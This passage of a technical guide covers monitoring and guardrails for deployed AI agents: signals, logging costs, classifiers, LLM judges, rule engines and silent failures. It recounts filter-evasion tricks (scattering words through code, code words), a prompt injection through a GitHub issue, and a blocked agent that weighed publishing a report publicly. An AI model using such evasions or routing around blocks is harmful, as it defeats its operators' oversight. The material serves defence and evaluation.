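
### Matching failure classes with indicators

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts production failures into six classes and pairs each with indicators. Its table also gives the number of real incidents in each class and their median time to detection.

| Class | Indicators | Real incidents | Median detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
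| Model drift (outputs change without a visible update) | Length of outputs; similarity to earlier outputs | 4 | 120 hours |
| Infrastructure | Error rate; slowest responses; memory use; length of queues | 4 | 2 hours |
| Integration | Share of the context in use; age of retrieved data; tool-call success rate | 10 | 48 hours |
| Evaluation (the measurements themselves are faulty) | Gap between test scores and results in use; results for separate user groups | 5 | 720 hours |
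| Safety and compliance | Searches for personal data; checks of citations; policy classifiers; completeness of logs | 13 | 72 hours |
| Operational processes | Table of hazards and alerts; list of response plans; test of who receives an alert | 0 | No figure |

The table is a good source of candidate signals, but the evidence behind it is thin. Bajaj worked alone, and some of the medians come from only four or five incidents that were serious enough to become public. The operational class is based only on six composite cases. A second engineer, whose own research the paper cites, sorted 20 incidents independently and agreed with Bajaj on all of them. This suggests the classes are clear, but does not show whether the indicators detect failures. Nobody has tested the thresholds either, and the paper gives two warning levels for a context that is nearly full and may lose text, 85% in one place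 and 90% in another.

Bajaj also proposes failure budgets, which set a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests, weighted by severity. An internal productivity tool is allowed 20 points per 1,000 requests, with a medium failure counting as one point and a critical failure as three. At 10,000 requests a day, the calendar agent's daily budget would be 200 points. The agent could disclose 33 private appointments in a day, each a critical failure, and still be rated "healthy", because 99 points is under half the budget. This kind of budget suits frequent minor failures, such as clumsy wording, but a serious hazard needs its own threshold.

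### A signal for each hazard in the register

The next table adds a signal, a threshold and a first action for each of the five hazards in the calendar agent's register. The owners are unchanged, and the numbers are invented.

| Hazard | Signal | Threshold | Owner | First action | Direct signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email contains details private to its recipient | The email repeats wording from an event that the recipient does not attend | One email | Developer of the agent | Hold the email and show it to the user | Only for repeated wording |
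| The calendar shows a fixed meeting at a new time | A meeting marked as fixed moves without a recorded approval | One move | Author of the prompt | Restore the old time and tell attendees | Only if somebody marked the meeting |
| Attendees have a time that differs from the calendar | Software reads the calendar again after a minute and compares it with the email | One mismatch | Engineer responsible for the calendar connection | Send attendees the correct time | Yes |
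| The agent can use calendars outside its task | A daily comparison finds permissions that are not on the approved list | One extra calendar | IT administrator | Withdraw the access | Yes |
| Users approve emails they have not read | The typical time between question and approval falls | Below 3 seconds for a week, when 12 is normal | Manager of the service | Ask a sample of users what they approved | **No** |

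If a single occurrence can do harm, the threshold is one occurrence. An indirect signal such as approval time needs a baseline, so the operator has to record it for several ordinary weeks before setting a threshold.

Some of Bajaj's indicators would miss these hazards. The tool-call success rate would stay at 100% if `update_event` reported success without saving the change. Reading the calendar again would detect the failure because it shows whether the change was saved. A search for personal data would find a phone number but might miss the health information in an email that says the user is having treatment at noon.

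The check for repeated wording can also miss paraphrases. If the agent writes that the user "is seeing a doctor", the email may share no words with the event's title. A second model could look for matching meaning, but it would also make mistakes.

Permissions are easier to monitor because the hazard exists as soon as the account has too much access. The daily comparison can find it before the agent opens anyone else's calendar. A separate alert on calls to other users' calendars would catch use of that access between comparisons.

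Approval time is at best weak evidence of whether a user read a notice, since a user may approve quickly because the notice is familiar, or slowly because they took a break. Bajaj distinguishes failures that an operator could detect with a measurement it hasn't deployed from failures that no function of the available signals can detect. The calendar mismatch was the first kind until the operator added the second reading. Unread approvals are the second kind because click records don't show what a person understood, so the operator has to ask people.

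The register should list "no direct signal" for such hazards. If the field is empty or contains only a normal-looking approval time, a manager may conclude that users are reading their emails.

### What storage costs and what the savings lose

Storage depends on the number of runs, the steps in each run and the size of each record. Assume 10,000 runs a day, 40 steps per run and 8 kB per step:

10,000 × 40 × 8 kB = 3.2 GB a day

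If the operator also keeps the model's whole 200 kB context at every step, the contexts take 80 GB a day. Most of this is repetition, because the same system prompt and calendar entries recur at each step. Storing the shared 200 kB once per run takes 2 GB a day. The operator then needs to list which pieces the model received at each step, and in what order. With 50 pieces per step and 32 bytes per reference, these lists add 0.64 GB a day.

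Storing only the last context of a run would take even less storage, but it would omit anything the agent dropped from its context earlier. For example, it would not show when the assistant that deleted more than 200 emails lost its instruction.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that retaining and processing a log of every step becomes impractical for a bank. Under the assumptions here, storage is not the main difficulty, since a year of 8 kB step records takes up about 1.2 TB, which fits on one ordinary disk. Larger systems and those that process images will need more. A person or program also has to examine the records, which can cost far more than storing them.

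Operators may still want to store less, to protect privacy and reduce cost. For the table, we assume that 30% of runs change an event or send an email, and that a short record without content takes 0.5 kB per step.

| Method | Storage per day | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full step records plus the whole context at every step | 83.2 GB | None of the recorded content |
| Full step records, with shared context stored once | 5.8 GB | None, provided the references still work |
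| Full step records without the shared context | 3.2 GB | Part of what the model received |
| Full step records for one run in ten | 0.3 GB | Everything about the other nine |
| Full step records for runs that act and a tenth of the rest; short records otherwise | 1.3 GB | The content of most read-only runs |
| Short records with hashes instead of content | 0.2 GB | All text that a person could read |

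Random sampling works well for estimating how often something common happens, but poorly for investigating a particular complaint. If the system records one run in ten at random, the trace for that complaint will be missing nine times out of ten. Sampling can also miss rare failures completely. If a fault affects five runs a day, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that a day's sample contains none of them.

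*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests keeping full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. Software has to make that choice at the end of a run, since nobody knows at the start whether the agent will take a high-risk action such as sending an email. Low-risk runs still need a short record of every call, because an agent that only reads a manager's calendar may be using access it should not have.

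A hash is a short code computed from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and in practice a changed text gives a different one. If the mail server has kept the original email, a hash can show whether it matches the one the agent sent. Without the original, the investigator can't tell from the hash what the email disclosed. Hashes also protect privacy less than they seem to, because anyone with the staff directory can hash every name in it and look for matches.

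Short retention removes evidence of slow failures. At 3.2 GB a day, seven days of records take 22 GB and ninety days take 288 GB. A seven-day limit would have deleted records of the first four days of the eleven-day index failure before anyone noticed it, along with the traces from around the change that caused it. For faulty measurements, the median detection time in Bajaj's small sample was 30 days, so even keeping records for a month would often not be long enough.

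The operator can keep different records for different lengths of time. Configuration snapshots and short records without text take little space, so the operator could keep them for a year and delete the content of emails and appointments after a month. An investigator could still tell when the agent's behaviour changed and which settings were in force, but could no longer read emails more than a month old. Some operators are also legally required to keep logs, which the section on incident reporting covers.

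## Checking content and actions while the system runs

A trace can show that the calendar agent emailed Bob about a medical appointment, but by then Bob has already received the email. A guardrail can block text or an action because it runs before either takes effect. It has to decide quickly, from whatever part of the run it receives, and it will sometimes block something harmless.

### Five places for a check

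The GitHub agent published private data after reading a stranger's note. Checks at five places would each have received different evidence of this.

| Place | What the check receives | In the GitHub case |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The user's message | An innocent request to look at open issues |
| Retrieved text and tool results | Outside text, before it enters the context | The planted instructions |
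| Output | The model's reply to the user | Text that the owner was entitled to read |
| Tool call | The tool's name and the values it will get | A change to a public repository, with private details in it |
| Whole run | The requests, calls and results so far | A stranger's issue, then a private repository, then a public one |

Some failures leave no evidence at any of these places. If the housing association's booking tool points to a test database, the tool call has the same name and values as a correct one. The association would have to read the booking back from the live system to find the fault. If nobody reads a queue at weekends, the run contains no record of that.

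Checking input and output separately also lets some attacks through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got past an earlier pair of filters at the AI company Anthropic. Some scattered the words of a dangerous question through a computer program and asked the model to reassemble them. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the reply looked harmless without the question. The researchers replaced the pair with a single check that reads each reply together with its prompt. It used about 50% more computing than the two filters.

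### Four kinds of check

The kind of check determines its cost and whether an operator can rely on it every time.

| Kind | Levels where it can reveal a failure | Time and computing | Guarantee or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Model; instructions and context | From almost nothing to one run of a small model | Probability |
| Language model as judge | Model; instructions and context; tools | At least one extra model call per check | Probability |
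| Fixed rule | Tools; permissions, when the agent uses them | Milliseconds | Guarantee, for facts that software can read exactly |
| Data-flow tracking | Instructions and context; tools; permissions | A quick comparison at each exit, plus the work of labelling | Guarantee, if the labels are right |

None of the four reliably identifies the level where a failure arose.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each new text a score. The operator sets a threshold, and the software flags every text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more unsafe texts but also flags more harmless ones.

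Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much computing and how many refusals classifiers add. Its classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls them constitutional because their training examples come from a written set of rules. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it also raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points.

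The 2026 version works in two stages. First, a linear probe computes a score as a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already produced while writing its reply. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

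Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, in a shadow deployment that scored traffic without acting on the scores. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Nobody reports how many of the flagged queries were dangerous, so the 0.05% cannot be read as a false-alarm rate.

The new system needs 3.5% as much computing as its predecessor. If the predecessor still added about 23.7% to the model's own computing, the new system adds about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the two papers measured different versions.

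The gain in security is less certain than the saving. In about 198,000 attempts, paid attackers found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. At the predecessor's rate, they would be expected to find three or four, but even at that rate they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

An operator that rents a model over the internet can't build such a probe itself, because it has no access to the model's internal numbers. It can buy or download a separate filter, but a filter with few false alarms may miss more attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested several filters on one set of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, PromptGuard 0.6%, and OpenAI's moderation service 2.2%. The paper's own system wrongly flagged 1.6%, more than Llama Guard 4 and PromptGuard, but it caught about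 94% of attacks in a test with one older model, compared with 72% for the best competitor.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that receives written instructions and a description of the case, and returns a verdict. An operator can change the policy by editing the instructions, without training anything.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a typical judge for tool calls. The judge receives the user's original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete proposed call, the tool's description and notes on its effects, and returns "allow" or "block". If the judge gives an invalid answer, crashes or takes too long, the software blocks the call, a policy called failing closed. The trained guard in *ToolSafe* (2026) first assesses whether the user's request is harmful, then whether the proposed action is linked to a third-party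 attack, and finally whether the call is safe.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. In auto mode, a language model decides whether to approve each risky action in place of the user. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the tool results. Anthropic withholds the prose because the agent could argue persuasively for a bad action. It withholds the tool results because hostile instructions tend to arrive in them, and a separate probe scans them instead. The model did worse at judging dangerous actions when it received everything.

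Because of this omission, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge can't determine whether the agent found that job in a search or made it up.

Developers also report limits to monitoring a model's written reasoning, since, as Anthropic notes, a model may conceal the reasoning that matters.

### Fixed rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing fixed rules, which don't interpret text the way a judge does. Each rule has an event that triggers it, one or more conditions, and an action to take if all the conditions hold. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the action is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or make the model reconsider.

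A similar rule for the calendar agent, in AgentSpec's notation, might read:

```
rule @check_outside_email
trigger
  send_email
check
  recipient_outside_company
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The condition is the name of a short program that somebody has to write. Here the program only compares an address with a list. A program that checks for a condition such as "contains sensitive information" would be much harder to write, and it might need a classifier or a judge, both of which make errors.

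The checks are fast. In the AgentSpec tests, loading the rules took 1.42 milliseconds and evaluating the conditions took up to 2.83 milliseconds on average, while a typical run of a programming agent took 25.4 seconds.

Wang and colleagues gave that agent 750 risky instructions. By their counts, it tried to run code in 422 cases and the rules fired in 333 of them, or 79%. They report a rate above 90%, which matches their counts only if two categories are excluded. In those categories, the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. When they inspected the 333 flagged programs, they let 58 through as harmless. In a second test, with a household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous action, but the robot completed fewer of the safe tasks (54.3%, down from 58.6%).

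Wang and colleagues wrote these rules for the same risks they then tested, so the results show that rules can stop hazards somebody has already described but are weak evidence that they can stop unforeseen ones. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the cases. These rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases, but some covered only the files named in the examples. For the robot, one generated rule banned all pouring, which would also stop it from watering a plant.

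In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which policies a gate in front of an agent's tools can guarantee. He imagines an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. Software can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by adding up the amounts, and it can guarantee that nothing goes out after the user has withdrawn permission. Both guarantees assume that every action passes through the gate and that the gate's records are correct. Software cannot guarantee a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients in the same way, because a person or a program must judge what counts as personal data.

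A gate that only allows or blocks actions also can't make an agent act. Ray's example is the policy that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the payment goes out, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow, and it can't reverse the payment afterwards. The same problem applies to the requirement that the calendar agent notify attendees. A gate could block every other action until the agent sends the emails, but if the agent stops, the attendees won't be notified of the change.

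Omissions of this kind are common. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a test with 580 scenarios, 52–57% of stronger models' failures were required tool calls that the agent never made. The guardrail in that test recovered 19.9% of all failures, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

### Data-flow tracking

Another AgentSpec rule prompts the user to inspect any program that both fetches a page from an unapproved website and prints or writes something. A program can meet both conditions even if its output didn't come from the page. Wang and colleagues say analysing data flow would make the rule more accurate.

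The calendar rule that Doshi and colleagues wrote is an example of data-flow tracking. Software labels each item when it enters the system, copies the label to anything derived from it, and compares the label with the destination before data leaves through a tool. It can also stop a paraphrase, because the paraphrase carries the original's label.

Once a private item enters the model's context, strict tracking has to label everything the model writes afterward as private, which causes many needless blocks or questions to the user. The operator can avoid this by keeping private items out of the context.

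### How guardrails did on real failures

Most published scores come from attacks or prompts that researchers made up for the test. Le Jeune and colleagues instead used the 68 public failures in their RealHarm collection. They wrote a corrected version of each conversation, changing only the AI system's replies, and ran ten moderation systems and three general language models on all 136 conversations.

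The results give each check's detection rate, the share of unsafe cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of safe cases it flags.

| System | Unsafe conversations flagged (of 68) | Detection rate | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (general model) | 61 | 89.7% | 5 | 7.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (general model) | 60 | 88.2% | 3 | 4.4% |
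| LLM Guard | 52 | 76.5% | 35 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (general model) | 51 | 75.0% | 2 | 2.9% |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 69.1% | 8 | 11.8% |
| Lakera | 38 | 55.9% | 33 | 48.5% |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 50.0% | 17 | 25.0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 48.5% | 1 | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 42.6% | 12 | 17.6% |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 42.6% | 19 | 27.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 35.3% | 12 | 17.6% |
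| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 11.8% | 0 | 0% |
| Perspective | 7 | 10.3% | 0 | 0% |

These false-alarm rates are the share of safe conversations that were flagged. They differ from the paper's "FPR" column, which gives the share of flags that were false, or one minus precision. LLM Guard's 35 false flags are 40% of its 87 flags but 51.5% of the safe conversations.

Many of the moderation systems check mainly for abuse, violence or illegal content, but more than a third of the RealHarm cases are misinformation. A filter without access to the facts can't distinguish an invented refund policy from a real one. Most of the systems also can't process a whole conversation, so they miss failures that depend on how one message relates to another.

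The comparison favours the general models in one respect, because Le Jeune and colleagues gave them RealHarm's own ten categories as instructions. GPT-4o may have had a further advantage because it drafted the corrected replies, which people then edited. But systems that can't take a whole conversation had an easier test for false alarms, because the researchers gave them only the corrected replies, without the users' often provocative messages. All three general models are from 2024 or early 2025, so the ranking is out of date. The results are still good evidence that a ready-made content filter can miss most of the failures that embarrass an operator.

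### Why most flags can be wrong

Half of the conversations in the RealHarm test were unsafe, but in normal use nearly all conversations are safe. Precision depends on that share:

precision = d × u / (d × u + f × (1 − u))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and u is the share of unsafe conversations. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 1,000 are unsafe.

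| What the operator counts as a flag | Unsafe conversations flagged | Safe conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flags it | 897 | about 73,500 | 1.2% |
| Azure flags it | 485 | about 14,700 | 3.2% |
| Both flag it, with independent errors | 435 | about 1,080 | 29% |

With GPT-4o alone, a reviewer would find one unsafe conversation in every 83 flags. At a minute each, reviewing all the flags would take about 1,240 hours.

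Requiring both systems to flag a conversation would in theory remove nearly all the false flags, but it would also miss more than half of the unsafe conversations. The figure of 1,080 is right only if a safe conversation wrongly flagged by one system is no more likely than any other safe conversation to be wrongly flagged by the second. That is unlikely, because both systems read the same text, and a joke about a bomb or a question about a violent novel could easily trigger both. In the worst case, GPT-4o would also flag everything that Azure wrongly flags, leaving 14,700 false flags. Both systems probably also flag more of the same unsafe conversations than the calculation assumes, since blatant abuse is easy for both to detect. This helps only a little, because Azure flags at most 485 unsafe conversations.

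Checks that use different information should share fewer errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe, which reads the model's internal numbers, matched a separate classifier's scores less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. According to Ray's analysis, if the information stays the same, no combination of checks can reduce false blocks beyond a certain limit without missing more violations.

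Small tests also leave false-alarm rates uncertain. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the 68 safe conversations, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.4% (by the rule of dividing three by the number of cases), or 44,000 false flags per million safe conversations. Its false-alarm rate on the harmless prompts in *GuardrailAgent* was 2.2%. Azure's service raised one false alarm and could have a true rate of nearly 8%. An operator should therefore measure the overlap between two checks on several thousand of its own safe conversations before relying on the product of their rates.

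A two-stage check saves money by using a cheap first stage that examines everything and flags generously, then a better but slower second stage that examines only what the first flags. In Claude Code's auto mode, the first stage answers only yes or no, and the second reasons about the case before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on real tool calls.

| | Harmless calls wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Dangerous actions missed (of 52) |
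|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cleared about 810 of the 850 harmless calls that the first had flagged, but it also cleared some dangerous ones. Because the sample included only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but accepted something vague as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to have its history overwritten.

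### Harm spread over several steps

Suppose the housing association lets its agent pay refunds of up to £50 without approval. Nine refunds of £45 to the same tenant in one afternoon would all pass that rule, though they total £405. Applying the £50 limit to the tenant's running total would stop the second refund.

Other series of actions have no quantity that a monitor can total. Suppose a user asks the calendar agent to free Friday afternoon. It moves one meeting, declines another, and then cancels all future sessions of a weekly meeting that keeps taking up that time. Each step follows from the one before, but the user would not have agreed to the last. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) studies such failures, including agents that drift out of their role, rewrite their goal or do extra work that nobody requested. Its comparison with AgentSpec used three default rules, covering file deletion,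 sending data out and access to system files, but an agent can rewrite its goal without doing any of these.

A judge can miss such failures even when it receives the earlier steps. *TRACE* (2026) lists gradual changes of intent, hidden triggers and sparse clues among the signs of risk in long runs. The judge in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* receives at most 20 earlier steps, so by step 40 it no longer has the first half of the run, apart from the original request.

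*StepGuard* (2026) trained a guard to check each tool call and examined all 575 of its errors on the test sets. In 79 of the 307 false alarms, the context looked suspicious but the agent had handled it safely. The 268 misses had more varied causes. In 47 of them, the guard misinterpreted what a tool does or failed to detect its malicious use. Detecting others required connecting the user's intent, the agent's authority and the effects of several calls.

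Having a judge read the whole run so far at every step takes a lot of computation. Over 40 steps, the judge reads one step the first time and 40 the last, or 820 in total, although software can reduce the computation by storing what the judge has already processed. A system can use less by keeping running totals with fixed rules throughout the run and having a judge read the whole history only before an irreversible action. A review after the run ends takes even less computation, but it can only report damage that has already happened.

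When one agent delegates work to another, the handover needs a check. Anthropic points out that the second agent receives its task as a user's request, so everything in the task appears to have the user's approval. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over. When the second agent finishes, the judge reviews all its actions, because text the agent read while working may have misled it.

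Blocking an action also changes the rest of the run. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then considered publishing the report on a public code-sharing site. A blocked agent may similarly look for another route. Ray shows that scores from recorded runs may therefore not predict how well a guard works in a live system, so an operator should test the agent with the guard switched on.

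There is still little research on long runs. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues sorted 262 papers on validating agents and related systems in *Beyond Component Testing* (2026). Only 14 of the papers mainly concern whether a system's behaviour remains acceptable over time.

### Blocking, asking a person, or logging

When a check flags something, the operator can block it, ask a person or only record it. People soon stop reading the questions, so asking is a less safe compromise than it looks.

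Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate would be reasonable even for careful users. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command.

| | Dangerous commands stopped (of 1,053) |
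|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode's classifier | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either of them | 943 (89.6%) |

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. Adding human review to the classifier would have caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

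The experiment is strong evidence that a long series of routine approvals gives little protection, although Anthropic sells the product and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. People may well be more careful with their own files. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users seem to pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with. Still, an operator has good reason to ask users a few questions about what the agent intends to do, and to leave routine steps to rules and classifiers.

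The harm from a wrong block depends on what happens next. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a run with 200 checked calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. If each block ended the run, as it does with the judge in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, long tasks would often fail. Auto mode instead returns the reason for the block to the agent, which can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns control to the user.

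Logging is enough when the harm is small or easy to reverse. It also suits a new check, because the operator can count the false alarms before letting the check stop anything. However, logging helps only if someone reads the log and tests that the check still works, as the next section describes.

An operator might make the following choices for the two invented services:

| What the check finds | Response | Reason |
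|---|---|---|
| An email contains data with a label that excludes its recipient | Block, and show the user the text | Nobody can recall the email, and the rule is exact |
| The agent wants to move a meeting marked as fixed | Ask the user | The question is rare, and the user knows the answer |
| A reply to a tenant may be rude | Log | The harm is small, and the classifier is often wrong |
| A filter flags a tenant's message because it contains the word "explosion" | Send the message to a person on duty at once | The tenant may be reporting gas |

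In the last case, blocking could cause the harm the association most wants to prevent. The same applies if the filter crashes on a Saturday night. Failing closed delays an outgoing email, but a tenant who smells gas needs to get through even when the filter doesn't work.

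## Finding failures that raise no alarm

Guardrails and alerts cover only the hazards that somebody has foreseen. In a silent failure, the automatic indicators show no problem, so an operator discovers it only by looking for it or by hearing from the people it affects. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that runs language models, describes the usual form, in which the server returns a success code and passes every health check but the answer is wrong.

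### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In force (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
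| Caching fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System-prompt line on brevity | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long Claude thinks before it answers. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and the company eventually reversed the change. This failure was only partly silent, because Anthropic had measured the drop in quality but misjudged how much users would mind.

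The caching fault came from an attempt to save computing. Claude Code sends the conversation so far with every request, and a cache keeps the servers from having to process the same text again. After a period of inactivity, the cache drops the conversation. Anthropic wanted Claude Code to delete the model's older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, to shorten the next request. A bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn. The agent kept working but lost track of why it had chosen its approach. If the user wrote while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The deletions also made the cache useless for these requests, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

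The brevity line told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

### Why tests and staff missed them

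The tests before the brevity line's release were too narrow to show the drop. The caching fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and the company's own staff because it appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One changed how messages queued on an internal server, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Some staff were also using a version for testing new features instead of the public one. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

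Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026) reports that he had 11 such sessions open and probably spends more time in them than in new ones. One heavy user's experience can't establish how common this is, but a company can count resumed sessions in its own records before deciding which cases are rare.

The complaints looked like ordinary variation because each change affected different users at different times. On 1 April, a user who started a new session had only the lower effort setting, while one who returned to an old session could also have the caching fault. Restoring the effort setting on 7 April could not have ended the complaints, because the caching fault lasted until 10 April. The brevity line was added on 16 April. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual mix of praise and complaint.

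Anthropic had seen this pattern before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The bugs at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ (2025).

After the 2026 failures, Anthropic announced that more of its staff would use the exact public version. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. Changes that could make answers worse will go through a waiting period and a gradual release. Anthropic is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code, because Opus 4.7 found the caching fault when it had that context, although Opus 4.6 did not. These measures target the causes, but Anthropic announced them three days after the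 last reversal, too early for evidence that they work.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, is another example. After users complained, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found a combination of smaller causes rather than a single large one. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user (Fitch, 2026), describes a further fault that began with a release on 1 October 2025 and remained after that investigation. Fitch explains that the fault gave no obvious error message and appeared only in released versions on some computers. Fitch reported its cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release.

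### Twenty-two silent incidents in one system

Companies usually publish only their largest failures, but *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents all 22 silent incidents that one system's operators fully investigated between 9 April and 2 June 2026. The system is a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its results through WhatsApp and Discord. It had 4,286 unit tests (automatic tests of small pieces of code) and 827 governance checks, which compare the system with written rules. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

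| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A standard text tool stopped at an invalid character, which disabled a monitoring script for 7 days |
| Mistaken design assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for 5 days |
| Error swallowed or diluted | 5 | A supplier's quota had run out, but the alert contained only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
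| Fabrication from polluted context | 4 | An error page became a news item |
| Omitted step or blind diagnosis | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The false news item came from a nightly job that looks for patterns across about 290 notes. An invalid character cut one request short, and the receiving software returned an error page. A logging function then wrote the error to the channel that the next program read as data, so the notes passed to the second stage contained lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The model, instructed to find common themes, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist, and the user received it as a routine digest. The most important repair was a single change, sending error messages to a separate channel. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal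 error into a believable statement.

A person reading the output as a user noticed about 70% of the silent failures. Typical clues were a digest that looked shallow and an analysis that never arrived. In the longest incident, a backup failed for 60 days because the operating system had denied the backup program access to the disk. It had also denied the diagnostic tools access, so they returned empty results, which the investigators recorded as normal.

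Wu also examined whether the governance checks could have caught the first 15 incidents. The checks would have fully prevented none of them and given a partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, the failure involved something that no check covered. Checks added afterwards blocked the same kind of failure, at least in part, for 13 of the 15. Such checks are therefore worth adding after every incident, but having more of them is weak evidence that the system is safe from new failures.

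These figures describe one system with an unusually attentive operator. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, ran the system, classified the incidents and judged the repairs, with no independent reviewer. The study includes only failures that the automatic indicators missed, so it can't show how many others the tests caught. It also omits undiscovered failures, some of which may have lasted longer than 60 days.

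A wider study, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), found 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs (17%) from seven agent frameworks, which suggests that silent failures aren't limited to Wu's system. The runs came from two collections of security tasks, and the failures were mainly security omissions that ordinary tests didn't catch, so the 17% rate doesn't apply to a calendar agent.

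### What each search could find

An operator can search for silent failures in five ways. The table gives estimates of what each would have found in four of the cases above. The estimates are judgements based on the published accounts, not test results.

| Search | Lower effort | Caching fault | Brevity line | Job missing from the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test tasks on the live configuration | Yes, with enough runs | Only with tasks that resume an idle session | Yes, with enough runs | No |
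| Comparison of declared and actual settings | No, the setting was intended | No, the fault was in the code | No, the line was intended | Yes |
| Gradual release with a control group | Yes | Yes, if resumed sessions are counted separately | Yes | No |
| Drift measures | Probably | Perhaps, through cache use | Only as shorter replies, which everyone expected | Yes, if something counts the outputs |
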